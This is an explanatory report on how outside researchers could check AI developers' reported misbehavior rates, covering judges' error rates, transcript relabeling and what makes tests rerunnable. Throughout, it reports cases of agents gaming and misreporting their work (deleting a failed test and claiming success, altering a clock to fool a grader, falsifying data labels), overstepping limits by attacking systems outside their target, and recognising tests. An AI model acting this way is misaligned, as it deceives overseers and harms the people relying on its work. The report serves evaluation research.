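# What Outside Researchers Need in Order to Verify AI Developers' Reported Misbehavior Rates

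## What developers report, and three ways to check it

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before release and publish part of the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks that can run to several hundred pages. Many cards now include misbehavior rates, each of which is the share of a stated set of runs or conversations that the developer counted as showing a given unwanted behavior. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first instruction to the final answer.

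Most of these rates concern agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps with little supervision. An agent can cheat by reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the task's author intended. It can also make a false completion claim, a statement that it did or checked something that it did not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case from real work in which an agent was assigned to convert a set of software tests. The agent deleted one test that it had failed to convert, then reported the whole set as converted, with a green check mark.

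Buyers and regulators want to know whether such behavior is getting rarer, and the rates developers report are the obvious evidence. But developers keep most of the information behind these rates private, so outsiders usually have to trust the rates without checking them.

### How a rate is made

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its new model cheated in 1.5% of coding runs (30 out of 2,000), down from 6% for the previous model. Real claims have the same form. A number like this depends on several choices.

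The developer has to pick a snapshot, a fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) together with its settings and safeguards. A product name is not enough to identify the snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI notes in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the older GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparisons differs slightly from the version in ChatGPT's chat.

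The developer then needs tasks or conversations. It can write tasks designed to elicit misbehavior or draw on real use, and the same model will have very different misbehavior rates on the two. The sampling protocol is the set of rules for which tasks, conversations and repeated attempts the developer ran and counted.

The model works on each task in an environment, which is the software form of the task, including its instructions, files, tools, network permissions and the machine on which the model acts. A scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions for acting as an agent. Changes to either can greatly affect the misbehavior rate. In one set of workplace tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask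 the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%.

Each run leaves a transcript, which records the instructions, messages, tool calls and outputs. It may also include the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out its answer. A grader, either code or another model, decides whether the run completed its task. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether the run shows misbehavior. The two roles have to be separate because a successful reward hack is a run that the grader passed. The judge's verdict on a transcript is called a label. Judges make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI judge to look for cheating and tested it against cases that people had found by hand. AISI still treats its rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some instances.

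The last step is to divide the number of flagged runs by the total number of runs, so a rate can't be calculated without the total. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved, 217 of them labeled as reward hacking. Nobody knows how many runs those users made, so the reports are evidence that the behavior happens but little help in estimating how often.

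### Figures from recent system cards

OpenAI opened its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra by reporting that, when faced with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

The system card describes a test based on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and added a honeypot, a second flag placed outside the target in the infrastructure that runs the test, where a model could reach it by an easier but unauthorized attack. The company built the test after its agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while working on similar problems. OpenAI discloses that it ran both models without their usual safeguards and chose the tasks for their difficulty.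 It also says that it did not build honeypot training exercises to target this test, though its training does penalize cheating elsewhere. It warns that a result of zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

Some basic facts are still missing. The card's text doesn't give the number of runs, and zero attacks in 50 runs would mean much less than zero in 5,000. It counts cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol "mounted a substantial attack" without defining how far a model has to go for an attack to be substantial. The card also puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.4% at the highest setting for how much the model reasons before acting, while the announcement's results table gives 48.2% for what appears to be the same test. A footnote to the announcement describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort." If that means the highest attack rate, the announcement's figure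 should be at least 55.4%, but if it means the best result, 48.2% may come from a lower setting. The two documents may also draw on different batches of runs. OpenAI does not reconcile the two figures, and an outsider has no way to do so.

Honeypot rates measure how often models misbehave when tempted. To measure behavior closer to everyday use, OpenAI simulated the release of GPT-6 Astra to its own staff. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation up to the final turn. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. An AI monitor then read the results, including the models' reasoning, and rated each one's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.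 OpenAI counted 34 flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

This disclosure is much fuller than the one for the honeypot. OpenAI gives the counts, the total, and a measure of realism. When a model had to pick the genuine transcript out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also ran both models on the same tasks. This matters because it had meanwhile expanded its categories of misbehavior from 6 to 11, so a rate copied from an older card would have counted different things. Readers of the invented claim would also want to know whether the developer got its 6% by rerunning the previous model or by copying the number. OpenAI's account of the simulation omits the monitor's instructions and how often the monitor errs at severity 3, and the tasks are internal.

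The misbehavior rate depends heavily on the severity threshold. Flags at severity 1 or 2 appeared in 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks, so the same transcripts yield a rate of 0.06% if only higher-severity flags count, or nearly 14% if milder ones do too. In summarizing these results, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions more than 54,000 tasks and "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity behavior. That is accurate, but a reader cannot tell from it that severe flags were rare for both models, or that milder ones were common.

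Elsewhere the developer reports a comparison between models. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work at four times the rate of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that the underlying rates will not match those in normal use, and it ran the test without the standard instructions its products include to prevent this kind of deception. The fourfold difference is useful for comparing the two models, but a customer cannot use it to estimate how many false reports to expect in a week of work.

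Anthropic has published a rate for a similar behavior. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5's descriptions of its own coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Digital Applied's other coding comparisons use Claude Opus 4.8 as the baseline, and these two percentages don't show whether Opus 4.8 was already close to 5%. They also don't show how many summaries were assessed or what counted as dishonest.

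Outside testers contribute some of the numbers in these cards, and occasionally report them more completely than the developers do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days. It found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Apollo gave the counts, readers can see how unequal the two samples were. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because GPT-6 Astra so often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

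### Recomputation, replication and independent measurement

There are three ways to check a reported rate, and they differ in what a match or a mismatch would prove.

Recomputation means recounting the developer's own records. For the invented claim, an outsider would judge the 2,000 transcripts again and see whether 30 come out as cheating. If they do, the figure follows from the records, though the records might still be incomplete or the tasks badly chosen. If they don't, either somebody miscounted or the two judges disagree about what cheating is, because the model, the tasks and the runs are all the same. The outsider can find out which by reading the disputed transcripts. Recomputation would be a good way to investigate the gap between 48.2% and 55.4%.

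Replication means running the developer's test again and producing new transcripts. A similar result shows that the test, as described, yields roughly the reported rate, and that the developer's result was not just luck. It does not show that the test measures what its name suggests, because an exact copy of the test has any flaws the original had.

In a small example from outside the companies, Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, closely reproduced another researcher's chess experiment. The instructions told GPT-6 Astra that the test concerned its ability to play chess, and the model had access to a chess engine, a program far stronger than any human player. It used the engine in 20 of 20 games and never disclosed it, as expected from the original experiment, so by the usual standard the finding had replicated. Hoang then wondered whether "your ability" might reasonably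 include available tools, and defined it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Engine use fell to 0 of 5 games. Five games is very few, but a drop from every game to none is hard to attribute to chance. The original rate was real and repeatable, and a good part of it seems to have come from an ambiguous phrase.

A replication can fail because the outsider used a different model snapshot, a different scaffold, or an older copy of the test. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card and added new results in an appendix. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to rule out such differences before they can treat a failed replication as evidence against the developer.

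Independent measurement means using a different test for the same behavior. Outsiders can do this without the developer's records or code, so it is the check they perform most often. The best current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

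OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan computes these figures as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. (Faisal's article has 0.8% "of scenarios", which cannot be right because one scenario out of 25 is 4%.) The margins are wide, so the order of models a few points apart is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

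These figures are useful for comparing models, because every model faced the same scenarios and no developer chose them. However, they cannot confirm any developer's own rate. Suppose OpenAI had reported a rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on an internal coding test. Because the two sets of tasks differ, a matching rate of 0.8% would be a coincidence, while a reported rate of 5% and the 0.8% figure here could both be correct.

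Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how far such results can diverge. In OpenAI's honeypot test, the model never strayed from its target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear how much its behavior was due to suspecting that it was in a simulation.

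OpenAI's 0% covers only two planted services in one set of problems, so none of this refutes it. But the evidence does count against the broader conclusion that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope. Independent measurement is most valuable for testing whether a result carries over to other situations, and agreement between several different kinds of tests would be good evidence that it does. Zhang's study extends the range further, to 8,600 real coding sessions with no planted temptation. It found severe overselling of success in around 2% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in around 2%.

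Outside tests need checking as well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a sound reason, to keep them out of training data, but this prevents other researchers from rerunning the benchmark. The firm pays for its public tests itself and sells private ones to developers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploitable flaws in coding and command-line tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one, and the count does not depend on a judge's opinion. By contrast with Gray Swan's test items, all of its environments and transcripts are public. Anyone can recompute or replicate the resulting rates, but future models may train on the answers.

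### What an outsider would need

To check the invented claim itself, and not just the behavior it concerns, an outsider would need five things from the developer.

To recompute the rate, researchers first need all 2,000 labeled transcripts, not only the 30 that the judge flagged, because any cheating the judge missed is among the other 1,970. To replicate the result, they need the grader and environment code, because a written description of a coding task rarely specifies every file, permission and scoring rule that might lead a model to cheat. The sampling protocol shows how the developer obtained these 2,000 runs, whether it discarded any others, and whether the previous model's 6% comes from the same tasks.

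Reasoning traces are evidence of intent. A model that edits a test file may have decided to fool the grader or may have misread the instructions, and the final code can look the same in both cases. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, the monitor relied on the models' reasoning for its verdicts, so someone with only the actions and outputs could not fully recompute even a published count. Finally, the outsider needs access to the model snapshot that produced the 1.5% figure, with the same settings and safeguards, and a way to confirm that it is the same snapshot.

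## Labeled transcripts: recounting the developer's own records

With the transcripts and their labels, a researcher can recount a misbehavior rate without running any model. This already happens with some public benchmarks. SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for coding agents to fix, has a public leaderboard, and its repository holds the transcripts behind the scores. Users noticed that agents could sometimes find the eventual fix in a project's version history. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, reports that people then used the stored transcripts to assess how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard. Outsiders cannot check the rates in most system cards this way.

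### What the developer would hand over

An auditor of the invented claim needs the 2,000 labeled transcripts and the written definition of cheating behind the labels. If the judge is a model, the auditor also needs its exact version and prompt. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* quotes OpenAI as saying that a prompted GPT-5.4 Thinking searched GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for thoughts about grading. That identifies the judge, but reproducing its labels would also require the prompt.

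The developer should also disclose where its staff overrode the AI judge. Suppose the judge flagged 45 runs and staff cleared 15 of them. An auditor who reran the judge would get 45 instead of the reported 30, and might conclude that the developer had hidden a third of the cases. Overrides can also bias the rate, because staff who review only flagged runs can remove false flags but can't add missed cases, so their corrections can only lower it. If they reviewed the new model's flags more thoroughly than the previous model's, part of the fall from 6% to 1.5% comes from that difference in review.

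A transcript can be hard to judge if the reviewer doesn't know the task. CAISI found that its AI reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and that they mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating. The reviewers became significantly more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution.

Some of the evidence may not be in the transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what happens on the machine running the test, including which files reached the grader and where the score came from. The researchers tried it on 60 tasks they chose because a verdict required this kind of evidence. Where the system gave a verdict, it was right 96% of the time, while a model that had only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. Because the tasks were chosen this way, 36% is a poor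 estimate of accuracy on ordinary transcripts, but the result is a good reason to ask for the machine's logs as well.

An audit also relies on the developer to provide complete and unaltered transcripts, and privacy limits what the developer can share when the transcripts come from real users.

### Relabeling a sample

Few auditors could read every transcript, so most would have to take a sample. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, the transcripts for the 2,000 runs in the invented claim would come to 20 million words.

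The developer first fixes the list of 2,000 runs. The auditor takes all 30 flagged runs and draws 200 of the 1,970 unflagged ones at random. The auditor makes the draw because a developer could pick 200 easy cases. Someone removes the labels and the model's name and shuffles the 230 transcripts together, because readers who know that a judge flagged a transcript tend to keep looking until they find something. At least two people independently label each transcript using the developer's definition, and they record how often they agree before settling their differences.

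Percentage agreement can be misleading when the behavior is rare. Two people who each flagged 30 of the 2,000 runs at random would agree on 97% of them, because both would leave nearly all the runs unflagged. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Suppose the auditors confirm 20 of the 30 flags and find one missed case in a sample of 200 unflagged runs. At that rate, all 1,970 unflagged runs would contain about 10 missed cases. Adding the 20 confirmed cases gives an estimate of 30 cheating runs, which matches the reported rate of 1.5% even though a third of the flags were wrong. But at 95% confidence, one miss in 200 is compatible with up to about 54 misses among the 1,970, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%.

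Even if the auditors find no misses in a sample of 200, there could still be about 30 among the 1,970 unflagged runs. A standard rule of thumb for a sample with no cases puts the 95% upper bound at three divided by the sample size, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%. If all 30 flags were correct, 30 misses would make the true rate 3%, double the reported rate. The auditors would have to read far more runs to get a much tighter bound. If they read half of the unflagged runs and found no misses, they could be fairly confident that there were no more than four, since each miss has an even chance of falling outside the sample and five misses would all fall outside it only 3% of the time.

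A developer might prefer to release only the 30 flagged transcripts, which are few and more interesting to read. If auditors confirmed that all 30 flags were correct, they would know that the true rate was at least 1.5%. But buyers and regulators mostly want to know that the rate is no higher than 1.5%, which the flagged transcripts cannot show. A judge that missed nine out of every ten cheating runs could produce the same 30 correct flags, and the true rate would then be 15%.

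### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

Often an outsider cannot relabel the runs but knows how accurate the judge was on a different set of transcripts that people had labeled. Two numbers describe this accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of runs with cheating that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of clean runs that it does not flag.

Let p be the true cheating rate. The judge flags a share Se of the cheating runs and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the clean ones. So:

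observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This holds as long as Se and Sp add up to more than 1, meaning that the judge does better than chance. For an observed rate of 1.5%, or 30 flags in 2,000 runs, the formula gives very different results for different judges:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Missed cases | True rate |
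|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.5% | 20 | 10 | 13 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 99.5% | 20 | 10 | 47 | 3.4% |
| 60% | 98.5% | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who reports low rates. Even a judge that correctly clears 98.5% of clean runs would produce 30 flags from 2,000 runs with no cheating. If specificity were lower, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that somebody had measured the judge's accuracy on transcripts unlike these.

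*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper notes that uncorrected rates are too high when the behavior is rare and too low when it is common. For the judge in the first row, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 1.2%.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, which matters a great deal when the behavior is rare. Suppose the developer measured the 99.5% specificity on 200 clean runs, one of which the judge wrongly flagged, and the 60% sensitivity on 50 cheating runs. By their variance formula, before adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval around the 1.7% estimate runs from zero to about 3.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having tested specificity on so few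 clean runs. With 2,000 clean runs, the interval would narrow to between 0.6% and 2.8%. To report a low rate credibly, a developer therefore needs to test its judge on many clean runs, which are tedious to label.

The comparison with the previous model's 6% is also difficult because a judge may be better at catching one model's misbehavior than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying the accuracy measured on one model to both can reverse the comparison, and in one of Fiedler's case studies the corrected estimate favored the wrong model with high confidence.

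Something similar could happen to the invented claim. If specificity is 99.5% for both models, but the judge catches 90% of the previous model's cheating and only 15% of the new one's, the true rates are 6.1% and 6.9%, so the new model is no improvement. That gap in sensitivity is extreme, but its direction is plausible. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a judge that relies on that reasoning may catch less of the newer model's misbehavior. Developers should report the judge's accuracy separately for each model they compare.

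The formula is of little use when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges that monitored agents handling transactions and found that the judges caught only around a fifth of the defect patterns. In one of its datasets the judge flagged no cases, and the paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is slightly too strong if the judge misses cases at random, because zero flags in 2,000 runs from a judge that catches one case in five would put the true rate below about 0.75%, compared with 0.15% for a judge that catches everything. But if the judge cannot detect one kind of cheating, zero flags are compatible with any amount of it.

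### How accurate the judges are

*MALT* (2025) is a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on software and research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built it to get human-checked transcripts for testing its own AI judges. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand and confirmed that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed behavior that could undermine an evaluation. Most of the second group came from models that METR had told to misbehave, and only 103 were unprompted cases of reward hacking. METR found these 103 cases by investigating suspicious scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using some automated classification.

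METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 transcripts are benign, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If 6% of the 1,970 unflagged runs in the invented claim were also misses, that would be 118 runs, and the true rate would be above 7%. The comparison is rough because METR's labels cover giving up early and several other behaviors as well as cheating. Still, it suggests that a developer's report of finding nothing is weak evidence unless someone has carefully reread a sample of the transcripts.

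On the hand-reviewed transcripts, METR's best AI judge caught 87% of reward hacking at a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of benign runs. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms by hand. No developer could publish such a judge's raw output as a misbehavior rate. In the invented claim, the judge would wrongly flag nearly 100 clean runs, over three times the 30 cases that the developer reported. If people then cleared all the false flags and 30 real cases remained, correcting for the 13% that the judge misses would raise the estimate only slightly, to about 34.

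METR also describes an obvious miss. An agent asked to make some code run faster instead altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Auditors who tried to save effort by reading only the unflagged runs with the highest suspicion scores would never have reached this one.

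Judges do worse on long agent transcripts than on short exchanges. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf models on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Four of the models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, and the share of reward hacking they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in their tasks and in how people labeled them, so length may not be the whole explanation. With the same prompt and threshold, the six models' false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%, so an auditor has to know which model did the judging. Even 2.2% would mean 44 false flags in 2,000 clean runs. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but the judge would miss more real cases.

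Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced TRACE in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding transcripts, some with reward hacks and some without, and 517 remained after three software engineers reviewed them. GPT-5.2, the best judge in January 2026, had an F1 score of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms. Newer models may well do better, but the gain from comparison is still useful for audits and is another reason for developers to disclose how they presented transcripts to the judge.

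How well AI judges agree with people also depends on the type of behavior. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 coding runs. The judges agreed well with the annotators on concrete questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking everything it did across a long log. Identifying many false completion claims would require the same kind of tracking.

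Developers and researchers often validate their judges on very few cases. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), an AI auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight verdicts, which the paper treats as support for its labels. But a judge that is right only 70% of the time would still get all eight right about 6% of the time. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used a larger check of 120 items labeled by two people. Across all its judges, 91% of positive labels were correct, and the judges identified 86% of the positives. However, most of those items tested whether a piece of text described a hack, so the pooled figures are the wrong ones for correcting a cheating rate. The judges that decided whether a response was itself a hack agreed with the human labels in 48 out of 60 cases.

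### Combining AI reviewers with human checks

CAISI has published one of the more detailed accounts of how to search for cheating at scale. Its past evaluations of AI agents had produced more transcripts than its staff could read, so it began with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers, which might, for example, flag every internet search. Staff read the flagged material, refined the rules, and saved their own verdicts to test later versions against. When several reviewer models disagreed about a transcript, staff took this as a hint that a rule was unclear.

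In the finished procedure, each reviewer model gets the transcript, information about the task, and a rubric with examples of what to count and what to leave out. For every suspected case, the model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI averages the reviewers' scores and counts cases with an average of at least 5.

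People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This deals well with false flags, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases and doesn't estimate how many. In terms of the formula, specificity is close to 100% after the human check but sensitivity is unknown, so the counts are lower bounds. Developers could adopt this procedure and also have people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the tool missed.

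Outside auditors may also want to use AI reviewers to relabel transcripts themselves. They would have to validate these reviewers in the same way, since a reviewer may accept an agent's account of what it did without checking it.

### What counts as cheating

The analysis so far assumes that each run has a correct label to compare with the judge's. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating the human verdict as the truth. But careful people disagree about labels. The engineers who reviewed TRACE had a kappa of 0.776 on whether a transcript contained a reward hack, which is good agreement but well short of complete. When the reported rate is 1.5%, disagreement over even one run in a hundred is large by comparison.

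A common dispute is whether to count failed attempts. In CAISI's results for SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks (1%) with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. CAISI also found 8 instances of the model editing the test files, which had no effect because the grader restores those files before scoring. Counting these could raise the rate to as much as 2.6%. The difference is much greater on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. Every model tried to guess the string on at least one puzzle, and some did so in a majority of their attempts, but no guess ever succeeded. For those models, the same transcripts could yield a rate near zero or above 50%, depending on whether a failed guess counts as cheating.

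Researchers have answered this question in different ways. MALT's labels include attempts, partly because METR wants to notice models trying to deceive evaluators before they become good at it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks, instructs its judge to count only what is in the submitted solution, so exploring an exploit and then dropping it does not count as cheating. Zheng and colleagues found similar inconsistencies between public benchmarks and relabeled 456 transcripts under a single definition. Three people reviewed each transcript.

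Another dispute is whether an honest mistake counts as misbehavior, since a judge often cannot tell one from a deception without the reasoning trace. For its own purposes, CAISI avoids the problem by asking whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. BaitBench likewise counts a solution that exploits a flawed score through ordinary optimization, even if the model had no plan to cheat. This is reasonable for checking whether a benchmark's scores are valid, but a customer who wants to know how often a model deceives people needs a narrower count, which should be reported under a different name.

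Rules can also be ambiguous. On CVE-Bench, in which agents attack a server through a known security flaw, some agents met the goal of disabling the server by flooding it with data. CAISI considered this cheating, but its instructions had not said that agents must use the flaw. The old instructions also banned looking up additional details of the flaw, so a strict judge could have flagged agents for downloading and inspecting the software's source code, which CAISI considered acceptable. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its reviewers produced fewer false positives.

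Definitions can also change after publication. Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised its section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The revision distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in ways that would undermine the meaning of the test. Oversight gaming is a subset of metagaming, so its count can't be higher, and a reader who confused the two could see an improvement where there was none.

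Suppose the 2,000 runs in the invented claim include 30 successful and clearly forbidden exploits, 25 failed attempts, and 15 shortcuts that the instructions did not rule out. The rate is 1.5% on the narrowest definition, 2.75% if failed attempts count, and 3.5% if the shortcuts count too. The rate would vary this much even if the judges made no errors. If the developer used the broadest definition for the previous model's 6% and the narrowest for the new model's 1.5%, much of the apparent improvement would come from the change in definition.

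Auditors can separate these disputes from ordinary mistakes by labeling the sample twice, first under the developer's definition to check the count, and then under their own. They can also record which verdicts were close. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked for, has its judges mark a verdict as a "tough call" when the action was near the limit of what the user had allowed. If 12 of the developer's 30 flags were tough calls, the developer could report 0.9% for clear cases and 1.5% for all flags, and readers who would set the limit elsewhere would know how much that changes the rate.

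## Grader and environment code: rerunning the developer's test

Relabeling checks the developer's count of one batch of runs. To replicate the result, an outsider has to rerun the test, which requires more than a written description. Anthropic (2026) had to correct its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the card described a grading change to BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include the change. Anyone who had built a grader from that description would have run a different test from the one behind the published scores.

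### What a rerunnable test contains

To rerun the test behind the invented claim, an outsider would need:

- the exact instructions, including any standing instructions that come before the task
- the machine image, a saved copy of the operating system and software with which every run starts
- the task's files
- the tools the model can use
- the network rules
- the scaffold
- the limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes
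- the checks on the model's work, both visible and hidden
- the grader

A change to any of these can alter the cheating rate of an unchanged model. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured several such effects using coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating:

| Change to the test | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
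| Stricter instructions, bugs in real software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the original, solvable versions of the short problems, the wording of the instructions did not change scores by a statistically significant amount. A developer could therefore change its instructions, see no effect on its ability scores, and not realize that it had greatly changed its cheating rate.

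Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR experiment with five versions of a prompt. The model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when "Please do not reward hack" was added, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, an outsider who knows only that the developer "told the model not to cheat" can't predict the effect and needs the exact text of the prompt.

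The machine image and the files can reveal the answer. CAISI found that agents had discovered the secret string for one hacking puzzle in a configuration file accidentally left in the environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents, describes 305 fixes that its researchers made across 114 environment repositories during one training run. One public environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained reference solutions on a side branch of the code.

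Network rules are hard to copy because "no internet access" can mean several things. When Anthropic tested models on a set of exam questions, it found that a model with an ordinary tool for opening web pages could use public websites to run its own code outside the test machine. The company switched to a tool that opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Public benchmarks may not specify the network rules. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline, and it discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

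Zhong and colleagues also found that a fuller scaffold, with more tools, led to more cheating on bugs in real software, though the pattern was less clear on short problems. Time limits affect ability scores. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, as very sensitive to timeouts and computing resources. A tight limit could increase cheating by leaving no time for an honest solution, or reduce it by ending the run before the model tries to cheat.

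The checks and the grader determine which attempts succeed. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but models did worse on solvable tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, though a model could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

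According to Anthropic's training data for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model cheated and got credit for it in about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding environments. In environments it shared with other recent models, it attempted to cheat in roughly 20% of episodes. The two figures may cover different tasks, but most attempts evidently get no credit, so a slightly more lenient grader could raise the rate of successful cheating many times over. Anthropic declines to compare attempt rates between models that trained on different environments.

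### Sealing off the answers

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has measured the combined effect of files and network rules. It used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. As on SWE-bench, agents may be able to find the existing fix and copy it.

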